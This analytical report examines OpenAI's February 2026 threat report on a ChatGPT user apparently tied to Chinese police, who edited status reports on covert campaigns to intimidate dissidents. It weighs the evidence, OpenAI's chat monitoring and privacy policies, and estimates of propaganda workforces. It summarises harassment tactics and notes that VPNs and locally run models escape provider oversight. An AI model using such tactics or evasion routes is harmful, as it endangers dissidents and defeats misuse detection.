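# OpenAI's February 2026 report on a Chinese campaign to intimidate dissidents, recorded in ChatGPT

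## Background to OpenAI's February 2026 report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published on 25 February 2026, is a 35-page report on people who used ChatGPT for fraud, propaganda and intimidation. The last and longest case study concerns a single account, now banned, which OpenAI linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month, but ChatGPT refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns, online and offline, against critics of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in China and abroad. Hacking is only a small part of what the term covers. From the status reports, OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement runs a large, sustained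 effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its investigators found online activity that resembled some of what the user described, but wrote that they could not prove or disprove all of the user's claims.

### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI can write about such campaigns because some of the people who run them type their plans and drafts into ChatGPT. Its series of threat reports began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which described five hacking groups with ties to governments, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to find them. The groups had mostly used its models for basic tasks such as translating, looking up public information and finding errors in code. OpenAI closed their accounts and promised to keep the public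 informed about such cases, reasoning that shared knowledge strengthens collective defence. It gave much the same reason two years later in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the short announcement that accompanied the February report.

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI published a report devoted to political influence campaigns, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to that month's edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The series has continued since the Chinese case, with *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October. Huo reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that Russian operatives in the October report had used ChatGPT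 to update their bosses, a practice similar to the Chinese user's habits.

OpenAI is an interested party, so confirmation from people outside the company is important. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot read the conversations behind them. It also connects the reports to its political positions. In the October 2025 edition, it presented them alongside its call for "democratic AI" and its advice to the US government on AI policy. On the day of the February release, Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, used the Chinese case in the company newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, to ask whether democratic societies would adapt fast enough.

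Each case study in the February edition has the same four sections. "Actor" covers whom OpenAI banned and where it thinks they were. "Behavior" covers what they did with ChatGPT and elsewhere on the internet. "Completions", the industry's term for a model's responses to prompts, covers the content the users asked for. "Impact" contains OpenAI's estimate of the effect of their activity.

OpenAI's estimate of an influence campaign's impact usually includes a score on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A campaign at level 2 is active on several platforms but hasn't reached any real community, while one at level 4 has reached mainstream media. The February report scores three of its four influence campaigns, but not the Chinese one. OpenAI wrote instead that the impact of the user's many tactics appeared to vary greatly, and Baker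 argued in the newsletter that anyone who measures China's operations by likes and retweets is missing the point. This argument has some merit, since a threat against one person's family needs no audience to work. But without a score, readers can't compare the Chinese campaign with the other three on the same scale.

The edition contains seven named cases:

- Date Bait: a romance scam, very likely from Cambodia, aimed at men in Indonesia
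- False Witness: fake law firms, and a fake FBI website, that offered to recover scam victims' money for a fee
- Silver Lining Playbook: accounts, likely in China, that drafted emails from a supposed consultancy to American officials and policy analysts
- Trolling Stone: comments in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina
- No Bell: an account, likely in Russia, that produced articles and posts criticizing the United States and its allies for readers in Africa
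- Fish Food: a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X
- China's "Cyber Special Operations": the account that is the main subject here

### Terms

OpenAI files the Chinese case under "Covert IO", short for covert influence operation, by which it means a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. Governments also try to exert influence openly, for example by arguing their case through an embassy or a state broadcaster.

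An influence operation is aimed at an audience, but much of what the user described was meant to frighten particular people or wear them down. A state's effort to silence or punish its critics abroad is usually called transnational repression. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator at OpenAI, used that phrase when he presented the findings to journalists, as Lyngaas reported in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* for CNN. A fake obituary of a living dissident can serve both purposes, because it deceives the people who read it and torments the person it names.

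An open-source investigation uses only material anyone can see, such as posts, account creation dates and archived web pages. OpenAI's investigators took details from the user's prompts, such as a hashtag or the name of a website, and searched for them online. They found matches, meaning public activity that resembles something the user described. A match supports the user's description but does not prove who was responsible for the activity.

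The user also mentioned several open-weight models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. These are AI models whose files people can download and run on their own computers, and they are unrelated to "open-source" in the sense used above. When people run a model this way, its developer cannot see what they do with it and has no account to close. OpenAI could therefore see only the part of the work that passed through ChatGPT.

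### The user and the Chinese police

China's public security organs are its police: the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing, provincial departments, and city and county bureaus. (The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, is separate.) The police deal with theft and traffic, and they also watch for political trouble. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June edition of the series, gives some idea of this mixture. It lists the requests that led the company to associate another group of accounts with the public security system, including requests for assessments of public-opinion risk around protests, school bullying, petitioners, incidents involving the police, and traffic enforcement.

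OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China. The Chinese users in the June report got around this with VPNs, which disguise where a connection starts by routing it through another place. OpenAI has not explained how the user in the February case connected, or how it established the link to law enforcement. It also did not name the user, the police force or the province.

Several news reports described the user more definitely than OpenAI did. Lyngaas wrote of a "Chinese law enforcement official" who used ChatGPT "like a diary", and Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) also uses the word "official". CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* describes the user as an official in one sentence and an agency in another. Other outlets stayed closer to OpenAI's wording. Bloomberg Government's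 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) uses OpenAI's own phrase, and Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* refers to "an individual tied to Chinese law enforcement", though its headline attributes the attempt to Chinese law enforcement itself.

OpenAI never calls the user an official in the February report. Its phrase "a Chinese security official" refers to someone the user quoted. The word "diary" isn't in the report either. Lyngaas attributed the diary comparison to OpenAI, so somebody may have made it at the press briefing.

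The difference matters because a person "associated with" the police might be an officer, a civilian employee or a contractor. A contractor is a real possibility, since OpenAI judged in its June report that the people behind one group of accounts probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments.

### Timeline

In October 2025, Sanae Takaichi of the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) became Japan's first female prime minister. The Associated Press's *Japan's parliament elects Sanae Takaichi as nation's first female prime minister* (2025) described her as an ultraconservative and reported that her struggling party had found a coalition partner only the day before the vote.

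The dates of Japanese political events below come from International IDEA's *Sanae Takaichi becomes Japan's first woman to serve as prime minister* (2025) and the German broadcaster DW. Those for the election come from Fortune (2026) and AFP's *Japan election results confirm super-majority for Takaichi's party* (2026). OpenAI is the only source for the user's requests.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
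| 4 October 2025 | Takaichi becomes president of the LDP | International IDEA |
| Mid-October 2025 | The user asks ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi; ChatGPT refuses | OpenAI |
| 21 October 2025 | Parliament elects Takaichi prime minister | International IDEA |
| Late October 2025 | Posts attacking Takaichi begin to appear under an unusual hashtag | OpenAI |
| End of October 2025 | The user asks ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which mentions that hashtag | OpenAI |
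| 7 November 2025 | Takaichi tells parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, which might require it to activate its forces | DW |
| 28–30 November 2025 | OpenAI's investigators record view counts and check whether the accounts of several targets are still active | OpenAI |
| 8 February 2026 | The LDP wins 315 of the 465 seats in the lower house, a two-thirds majority | Fortune; AFP |
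| 25 February 2026 | OpenAI publishes its report | OpenAI |

When the user first asked for help, Takaichi led the LDP but was not yet prime minister, although OpenAI's summary says the user tried to plan an operation against "the Japanese prime minister". OpenAI names her public criticism of the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, as the cause, but gives no date for it. Her remarks about Taiwan, which infuriated Beijing, came about three weeks after the request and so cannot have prompted it.

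The investigators made their checks almost three months before OpenAI published the report. A video with four views on 28 November may have gained more later, and platforms may have deleted other posts before the checks. OpenAI has not said when it banned the account.

Jiji Press misdated the release to Thursday, 26 February, probably because it was already Thursday in Japan. Axios wrote that the election was "last month", but it took place in the same month as the report, seventeen days earlier.

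### Kinds of evidence

What OpenAI learned directly about the "cyber special operations" all comes from one account. The status reports are good evidence of what the user wanted on record about the work, including its methods and supposed results, but much weaker evidence that the results were real. People who report on their own unit have reason to make it look busy and successful. OpenAI warned of the same problem in the two Cambodian scam cases, where its main source was what the scammers had typed.

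Matching posts help show whether anything like the described activity took place. A rare hashtag is stronger evidence than a common insult because two unconnected groups are unlikely to invent the same one. Outside researchers can also check OpenAI's interpretation. If people who never saw the ChatGPT conversations find fake accounts attacking the same targets in the same weeks, the case no longer depends only on OpenAI's account of one user.

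It is harder to establish from public posts who runs the accounts. Social media companies hold login records and other private data that can link accounts to each other and sometimes to an operator. In 2023 Meta's own investigation linked Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts from China, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Court records also help show whether Chinese police had done this kind of work before. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States. Its filings contain detail that no outside researcher could obtain, though a charge remains an allegation until prosecutors prove it.

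Some of what the user described would leave no trace online. If men posing as US immigration officials did visit a dissident, as the user claimed, confirmation would have to come from the dissident, a witness or government records.

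## The ChatGPT account that served as a work diary

OpenAI learned about the "cyber special operations" because the user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit and polish status reports about them. Each request put another account of the work on OpenAI's servers. The documents were more like an office worker's reports to a manager than a diary, which is what the press compared them to. OpenAI calls one of them a monthly report.

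### How one account exposed a wider operation

A request to improve the wording of a work report looks harmless, and OpenAI mentioned no case in which ChatGPT refused one. OpenAI also did not say whether the user pasted in the drafts or attached them as files, though CyberScoop described them as uploads.

The user's drafts described teams in the same province and mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China, so one person's writing gave OpenAI a view of an organization with hundreds of staff. But OpenAI has not described any chats by a colleague that might confirm or contradict the drafts.

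Finally, OpenAI searched for matches online. This worked best with names and phrases that few other people would use. In one prompt, the user claimed that the teams had built a website to publish sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same Chinese phrase is the logo of Revealscum, a website that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 and linked to the Spamouflage network. OpenAI also checked when accounts had first appeared, and whether an account that attacked one of the user's targets had attacked others.

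This matching is less exact than OpenAI can sometimes do. In the Fish Food case, its investigators could find comments that ChatGPT had written posted word for word on X or Telegram. The posts they found in the Chinese case did not appear to come from ChatGPT, so they had to compare the user's description of an event with traces of an event, and the same description could fit more than one event.

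### Plans, reports and lists of tactics

The user mainly asked ChatGPT for help with the campaign against Takaichi and with status reports. The request about Takaichi is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that anyone carried out the plan. The status reports describe work that had supposedly already been done. OpenAI describes both a plan and a later report only for the Takaichi campaign, and that report broadly followed the plan's structure. This suggests that the user had some part in planning the campaign and wasn't just editing colleagues' writing.

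At different times the user referred to more than 100 tactics, sorted under themes such as manipulating narratives and exploiting platforms. This material sounds more like a manual than a plan or a report on a particular event. OpenAI also describes some actions as completed and others as possible. It writes that plain-clothes officers "had put up" hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, but that officers "might make" false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. Chinese verbs have no tense, so this distinction may come from the user or from OpenAI's paraphrase, and readers would need the original text to tell which.

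### How far to trust the status reports

The status reports are more credible about methods than a public statement would be, because the user wrote them for superiors and had little need to make the work look respectable. The user presented forgery, impersonation and attempts to damage dissidents' mental health as achievements, which a Chinese government spokesperson would never do. Superiors who know the work would also notice if the user invented a method.

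The user's claims about results are less credible. According to the user, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely because of the harassment. A superior would like to hear this, and it is very hard to check. Even if a dissident stopped posting, the cause might have been illness, boredom or a new job. OpenAI looked at three targets' X accounts on 30 November 2025 and found all three still active.

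The user recorded some failures. By the user's own assessment, platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, and only a tiny fraction of the unit's posts on Western platforms drew more than 300 shares or comments. These figures make wholesale exaggeration less likely, because someone who only wanted to boast would have left them out. But a unit that keeps losing accounts might also mention its losses to explain poor results or to ask for more staff.

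Researchers have encountered self-serving internal documents before. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, examined leaked documents from a long-running, Kremlin-backed influence operation in an article titled "The Lies Russia Tells Itself". In an interview with Lawfare, he described a feedback loop in which collective fear of influence operations helps create the threat. Both sides may have an incentive to exaggerate here too. The unit gains if its superiors think the operation is large and effective, and a company that exposes an operation gets more attention if the public thinks so.

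Parts of the status reports are second-hand. For instance, the user quoted a Chinese security official's account of forged US county court documents, and OpenAI then translated and summarized it. The official conceded that the operators had not completed the attempt, which would be an odd admission if the official had invented the story to claim a success. The user's claims about teams in other provinces were presumably second-hand too, since OpenAI gives no sign that the user worked with them.

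ChatGPT may also have shaped some of the text. One of the user's staffing claims comes from a report that the user asked ChatGPT to help draft, and OpenAI does not show which words were the user's. A model can easily make a vague claim sound confident when it polishes a report.

It is also possible that the user made much of this up, perhaps from press reports. Some of the matches don't rule this out because the events were already public. In October 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service described the fake death notices for the dissident Jie Lijian, and seven months later OpenAI published its findings on Revealscum. The anti-Takaichi hashtag is much harder to explain this way. The user mentioned it at the end of October 2025, when it had only just begun to appear in small numbers on a few platforms. The user must have been involved in the campaign, known someone who was, or stumbled on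 some very obscure posts.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Outsiders could judge all this better if they knew more about the account. OpenAI has not published:

- the user's name, police unit or province, although it refers to claims about "their province"
- how it found the account, and what evidence links the user to law enforcement
- when the user opened the account, how many status reports it contained and when OpenAI banned it
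- the full text of any prompt, or of ChatGPT's refusal

OpenAI's case study quotes a few of the user's terms and two versions of the hashtag, but no complete sentence from a status report. For the Date Bait case in the same edition, OpenAI printed a translated excerpt from a status report on the victims of a romance scam, with parts blacked out. It could presumably have done the same here. It gave no reason for not doing so, but it may have feared that an excerpt would identify the user or that describing OpenAI's own methods would help other operators avoid them.

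OpenAI dates few of the prompts, which also makes the status reports harder to assess. Some of the events the user described took place in 2023 or 2024. The monthly report mentions DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, so the user can't have written it before then. For most of the other prompts, readers can't tell whether the user was describing current work or old campaigns. This matters for Jie's case, because a description from August 2023 would predate the Voice of America article and be much stronger evidence than one from 2025.

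A more serious gap is that the February report does not explain the basis for linking the user to law enforcement. OpenAI does not simply believe what users write about themselves. In its June 2025 edition, it said it had no independent evidence for one user's claim to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department. In its June 2026 edition, it said it could not establish the precise institution behind a group of accounts whose users wrote like members of the public security system. It gave no such warning about the February user, so it may have had better evidence, but readers cannot check this.

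Near the end of the case study, OpenAI acknowledged that despite its search for matches, it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims". It still concluded that the user's activity "paints a clear and consistent picture" of how Chinese law enforcement approaches such operations. That consistency is weaker support than it sounds, because almost all of the picture comes from one person, who could have exaggerated and still been consistent.

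### Work documents in other OpenAI cases

Other influence operators have used ChatGPT for internal paperwork. The closest earlier case is Sneer Review, a network that OpenAI described in June 2025 and thought likely to come from China. Its operators used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, many of them in English or Chinese, and to draft what appeared to be internal documents. One was an essay, in the style of an official public security text, on how members of the security organs should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. Another was a performance review of the network, with timelines, a list of target platforms and instructions for maintaining the accounts.

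Reporters noticed the performance reviews at the time. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), an article on the June edition, quotes Ben Nimmo of OpenAI describing "a growing range of covert operations using a growing range of tactics". It also mentions another Chinese operation that had used ChatGPT to write marketing materials about its own work.

Sneer Review helps test how accurate such documents are, because OpenAI could see both the paperwork and many of the posts. OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media "closely mirrored" the procedures in the performance review. This supports the view that operators tend to describe their methods truthfully. The case also shows how they could mislead their bosses about results. The operators generated 220 comments about a TikTok video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani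 activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The video displayed 199 comments, most of which the operators had probably written themselves. A manager who saw only the total might have thought that other users were responding to it.

The same edition includes a similar case from the Philippines, which OpenAI linked to a marketing company called Comm&Sense. The company's sales pitches said it had created five TikTok channels to promote President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Investigators found all five channels, but none of the comments they identified from the campaign had drawn more than nine replies, likes or shares.

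The June 2026 edition contains the closest later parallel. The operators of one Chinese cluster, which OpenAI called Data Center Bandwagon, asked ChatGPT to write and edit work reports about their social media accounts. In a report on Facebook, they discussed how to build believable personas with posts about daily life, how to use groups and advertising tools, and how to keep backup accounts so that the platform would not notice that the accounts worked together. A second cluster, Tech and Tariffs, also used ChatGPT to edit work reports, but OpenAI gives few details of them.

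The operators of Data Center Bandwagon also targeted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", whom the user in the February case had described as a target. They asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li and for short insults to direct at the X account of Li's team. ChatGPT refused to write the insults. These requests make the user's claim about Li more plausible, because they came from a separate set of accounts. The shared target does not prove a connection between the operators and the user, since many people who work for the Chinese state might target Li.

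In these documents, the operators in the June cases mostly wrote about accounts that they ran themselves and partly filled with ChatGPT's text. The February user's status reports summarized the work of many teams, and the user did not use ChatGPT to write the posts. The status reports therefore revealed a bigger operation, but OpenAI had fewer ways to check them.

In all of these cases, people who were trying to hide an operation from the public described it in detail to an American company. They may have thought of ChatGPT as office software and forgotten that someone could read what they typed. In June 2025, OpenAI said of a job fraud case resembling North Korean schemes that using AI at every step had probably made the fraudsters more efficient but had also "increased their exposure".

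### What OpenAI can read, keep and pass on

OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated on 18 May 2026, allows the company to use personal data to prevent misuse, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". "Content" includes prompts and uploaded files. OpenAI also collects internet addresses, time zones, times of use and details of the user's device. Such data can help investigators work out where a user is, although a VPN disguises some of it. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, who have separate agreements.

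The user in the February report wrote under an earlier version of the policy, but OpenAI already claimed a right to use prompts to counter misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* noted this in October 2025, the month the user asked for the Takaichi plan.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that automated systems look for possible violations and that staff may review what they flag. The systems include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes the process more fully. Trained reviewers read a flagged chat or account together with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account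 and may also close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.

An automated system that looked only at the instruction "polish this report" would have no reason to flag it. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", which might explain how it noticed the account. The refused request for a plan could also have drawn its attention. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

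When users delete chats, OpenAI normally removes them from its systems within 30 days, but its privacy policy allows exceptions for security, fraud, abuse and legal duties. If OpenAI bans an account, it may keep the data to protect its services from further violations, and the policy sets no time limit. The user in the February report therefore could not have relied on deleting the chats to remove the status reports.

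OpenAI can pass chats to the authorities in two ways. The first is in response to a demand. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in effect since January 2026, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain what a user wrote. A subpoena may be enough for details such as a name or payment record. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. It usually tells users about a demand before it hands over their data. It accepts some requests directly from foreign governments, but they must be consistent with international human rights norms, among other conditions. A request from the Chinese police for a dissident's chats would be unlikely to meet the human rights condition.

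Such demands are rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the company received 75 requests for content between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. These figures exclude national security requests, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges.

The second way is for OpenAI to volunteer the information. Its privacy policy lets it share a user's data with governments, other companies or third parties if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the user has broken its terms or the law. The warrant rule limits what the police can demand, but it does not stop OpenAI from offering them data they have not requested. In its case study on the February user, OpenAI did not mention giving the chats to any government.

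### The privacy objection

OpenAI's ability to inspect chats, which exposed the Chinese user, also applies to everyone else who uses ChatGPT, including dissidents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, says a single chat can reveal the kind of private detail that people once kept in a handwritten diary. Its examples include questions about abortion pills, safety at a protest and how to leave an abusive partner. EFF argues that without privacy protections, people would hesitate to use AI to learn, express themselves or seek help.

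EFF's main worry is the police, and it wants AI companies to insist on warrants and fight bulk requests in court. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argued that US law already protects both prompts and the model's answers as the contents of electronic communications, and praised OpenAI for demanding warrants from the start. Pfefferkorn also warned about the company's ability to search its records. If OpenAI can find the one account that entered a particular prompt, it can probably also list every account that did, and the police might ask for the list. Investigators who look for covert operations need much the same ability.

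Warrants do not answer the objection to OpenAI's own monitoring. Someone afraid to ask a question because a stranger might read it may not care much whether the stranger works for the police or a technology company. OpenAI's own statements make this objection harder to dismiss. Its *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) protested against the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations and called such data "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". OpenAI published it on 12 November 2025, about two weeks before its investigators checked the targets' accounts in the Chinese case.

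OpenAI says it monitors selectively and under supervision. In its post on community safety, it wrote that reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential, and that it tries to balance safety with "privacy and other civil liberties". In its October 2025 threat report, it said that focusing on patterns of behaviour helps it catch abusers without disrupting ordinary users' work.

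These are reasonable safeguards, and the February case is a strong argument for monitoring, because the account's holder was documenting the harassment of people who had criticized a government. But outsiders can't check how well the safeguards work. OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives, but none of these policies and posts includes figures for how many conversations its own staff read or how often they find nothing wrong.

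## Size and organization described in the status reports

In different status reports, the user gave several figures for the size of the "cyber special operations". Some apply to one province or one unit, and for others OpenAI does not say how much of the country they cover.

| The user's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 300 operators | People in the user's province who worked on influence operations, on Chinese and foreign platforms |
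| Thousands of accounts | Accounts the operations used, many of them fake or under the operations' direction |
| Over 300 platforms | Foreign social media platforms on which the operations were active |
| Millions of posts | Posts on Chinese networks, such as Weibo and WeChat |
| Tens of thousands of posts | Posts on foreign platforms |
| Over 50,000 posts | Posts by the user's own unit on over 200 Western platforms |
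| Under 150 posts | Those of the unit's 50,000 that drew more than 300 shares or comments |

OpenAI gives no period for any of the post counts, and 50,000 posts in a month would suggest a much larger operation than 50,000 in three years. It also doesn't say whether the broader totals describe the whole country. The broader foreign total is "tens of thousands" of posts, which normally means fewer than 100,000, and the user's unit alone claimed more than 50,000 on Western platforms. One unit is unlikely to have made over half of a national program's foreign posts, so unless the two figures cover different periods, the totals probably describe the user's province or something smaller.

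By the user's account, Chinese networks received at least 20 times as many posts as foreign ones. Some press accounts combined the figures for the two. Taiwan News wrote that operations on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms had generated "millions of posts with hundreds of operators", which could easily lead readers to conclude that foreign platforms had received millions of posts.

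### OpenAI's estimate of "at least hundreds"

OpenAI's own estimate is "at least hundreds of operators" across China. It inferred this from the user's references to 300 operators in their province and equivalent teams in other provinces. The estimate is cautious, since 300 people in one province would already satisfy it, but it depends on the user having told the truth.

OpenAI was cautious about other numbers too. Its summary changed over 300 foreign platforms to "scores of platforms" and over 100 tactics to "dozens". Sasha Baker wrote of "dozens of platforms" in OpenAI's newsletter. OpenAI has not explained the lower numbers, but it could confirm very little of the user's count, naming only eight foreign platforms on which it had found matching activity. It was less careful about accounts. The summary refers to "thousands of fake accounts", while the body of the case study says only that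 many of the thousands were fake or took direction from the operation, so some may have belonged to real people who cooperated.

Multiplying 300 operators by the 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of mainland China gives 9,300, but this is not a reliable national estimate. The user did not say how many provinces had such teams or how large they were, and an "equivalent" team might do the same job with a tenth of the staff. Provinces also differ greatly in population: Guangdong has well over 100 million people, while Tibet has fewer than four million. Nor is the user's province a random sample, because OpenAI learned about it from someone there using ChatGPT for paperwork, and a province with a big, ambitious program produces more paperwork.

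It is also unclear who counts as an operator. The 300 might all be full-time police, or might include contractors and officers who post for an hour a week. Some staff may also move between levels of the police. China Digital Times' *Special One-Month Reconnaissance Operation Against Overseas Cyber Forces* (2023) describes what appear to be leaked instructions from the Ministry of Public Security summoning more than 40 computer specialists from around the country to Beijing for a month. Their task was to combat "overseas cyber forces" in the battle for public opinion. If a province and the ministry both counted an officer on such an assignment, a national total would include that officer twice.

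### Provincial police and private contractors

The leaked instructions, if genuine, and the structure of the police both support the user's claim that people in other provinces did similar work. In *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, Goto and Seto (2025) treat the ministry and its local organs as one system that has expanded its covert work beyond China's borders. The ministry can therefore assign the same task to corresponding departments in different provinces.

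At least two kinds of police unit could have produced the status reports. Chen (2022), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, described the ministry's provincial network security detachments, which look for intrusions, investigate internet crime and remove what the CCP considers "harmful information". The other is the political-security police, which China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, calls China's domestic secret police. Its ministry-level unit is the First Bureau, the ministry's most powerful department, and provincial police departments have their own versions. The user's work combined the online skills of the network security detachments with the targets of the political-security police.

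A count of police staff would also leave out private companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes an industry of "public sentiment" firms that combine data analysis, AI and information manipulation to serve the CCP's security priorities. They work mostly on opinion inside China, though some have begun to work on Western social media.

Goto and Seto note that of the ten Chinese suspects in an American hacking indictment that became public in March 2025, eight worked for a private company that took commissions from government agencies, and two were local police personnel. If influence work also used more contractors than police, the 300 people the user reported could be only a small part of the workforce, though that figure could already include contractors.

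### Engagement on Western platforms

The user reported that fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts were successful, a rate below 0.3%. These are the only figures that connect the unit's output to its results. The unit averaged about 250 posts per platform, though it presumably concentrated on a few and barely used the rest.

Three hundred shares or comments is a lot for an ordinary account, so a post that got fewer may still have found some readers. OpenAI doesn't say how many posts fell just short, how many got no response, or whether the user added shares and comments together. The figure doesn't include likes or views. It also leaves out private messages and false complaints to platforms, which were never meant to attract an audience.

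Even the successful posts may have drawn little outside response, because the operators may have supplied some of it, as they did in the Sneer Review case. OpenAI wrote that posts by another Chinese network, which it called Nine emdash Line, often got replies or reposts only from the network's own accounts. With thousands of accounts available, the user's colleagues could have pushed some posts past 300 without outside help.

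The people who ran the campaign wanted a public response, but they seldom got one on Western platforms. Someone in the unit had evidently counted shares and comments, and the user thought the result worth recording. Baker, however, would rather judge such operations by their "institutional capacity" than by virality.

### More than 100 tactics

OpenAI did not publish the user's list of over 100 tactics. It gave five themes and a number of examples, without matching one to the other, but the examples fit the themes fairly well:

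- **Manipulating narratives:** flooding conversations critical of the CCP with favourable or irrelevant material
- **Amplifying or suppressing content:** using fake accounts to spread the operation's posts
- **Attacking critics' legitimacy:** spreading false claims and negative stories about them
- **Social and psychological pressure:** targeting dissidents' mental health and their families
- **Exploiting platforms:** reporting dissidents' accounts for invented violations, sometimes with fake evidence

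The total number of tactics depends on how narrowly each one is defined. False complaints about spam and false complaints about harassment could count as one tactic or two, and a unit that wanted to look inventive would count two. The list may also include ideas that were only discussed in some updates, such as infiltrating and influencing Western platforms.

We learn more about the organization from the list than from the number, because somebody had collected methods from different campaigns and sorted them by purpose. The user also described work that comes before and after posting, such as profiling targets, recruiting online influencers and censoring unfavourable comments. OpenAI does not say whether separate teams did these jobs. AI models for monitoring, translation and writing also appear in the updates, and most of them ran on local computers.

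### Online and offline work

The user repeatedly stressed the importance of combining online and offline operations, especially against critics inside China. Chinese police have their greatest advantage over a marketing company here, because they can question people, find out where a critic's parents live and visit an employer. If they know who is behind an account, they can put pressure on that person without having to persuade any readers.

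Online and offline work could support each other. In one of the user's examples, an online post led to an arrest. In another, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters, photographed them, and circulated the pictures online as if they were authentic. A provincial structure suits this work because dissidents abroad may still have relatives in a particular town, where the local police can reach them. The police have no such powers outside China, which may be why the user's foreign examples included men disguised as US immigration officials.

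The figure of 300 probably understates how many people took part in this combined work. It covers operators engaged in influence operations "across Chinese and foreign platforms" and may not include the officers who carried out an arrest or visited a landlord. Those officers may have spent most of their time on ordinary policing, so it would be hard to say how many worked for the "cyber special operations" even with full access to the records.

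### Estimates of China's online propaganda workforce

Published estimates of China's online propaganda workforce are far larger than anything in the status reports, but they mostly cover other parts of the state. The most careful study, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017), estimates the number of posts rather than people. It analysed leaked emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district in Jiangxi province with about 468,000 residents, and estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts in 2013.

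The researchers extrapolated their national figure from one district. The leaked emails contained 30,215 fabricated posts from one year. Because the leak covered only some of the accounts they could identify, they scaled this up to 154,216 posts for the district, or 0.531 per internet user. They then assumed the rest of Jiangxi had about the same rate, which gave 10.65 million posts for the province, and extended the provincial rate to China's 618 million internet users.

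Even with this much information, the result is sensitive to small choices. King and colleagues used an online population of about 20 million for Jiangxi to estimate its posts, but 14.68 million to calculate the provincial rate. Using either number in both steps would reduce the national total to about 328 million. They published their assumptions so that others could adjust them. OpenAI has not named the province or given the period in the February case, so there is no equivalent starting point for an estimate.

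King and colleagues' estimate for Jiangxi is of the same order of magnitude as the user's "millions of posts" on Chinese networks, so the user's claim isn't outlandish for one province. The similarity is only weak evidence, though, because the posts came from different agencies more than a decade apart. King and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the police might also fabricate posts, but they did not measure this. The posts they studied were mostly cheerleading for China and the CCP, and almost none argued with critics. The user's colleagues also used irrelevant material to drown out discussion, but they targeted named opponents as well.

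King and colleagues cite academic estimates of 250,000 to 300,000 paid commentators and journalists' estimates of 500,000 to 2 million, without endorsing either. *A Different Kind of Army*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 2 million paid commentators and more than 20 million part-time volunteers. Those totals come from a Communist Youth League text, and the league had recruitment quotas to fill, so many of the volunteers may have been volunteers mainly in name. Active volunteers generally had to post one to 25 comments a month.

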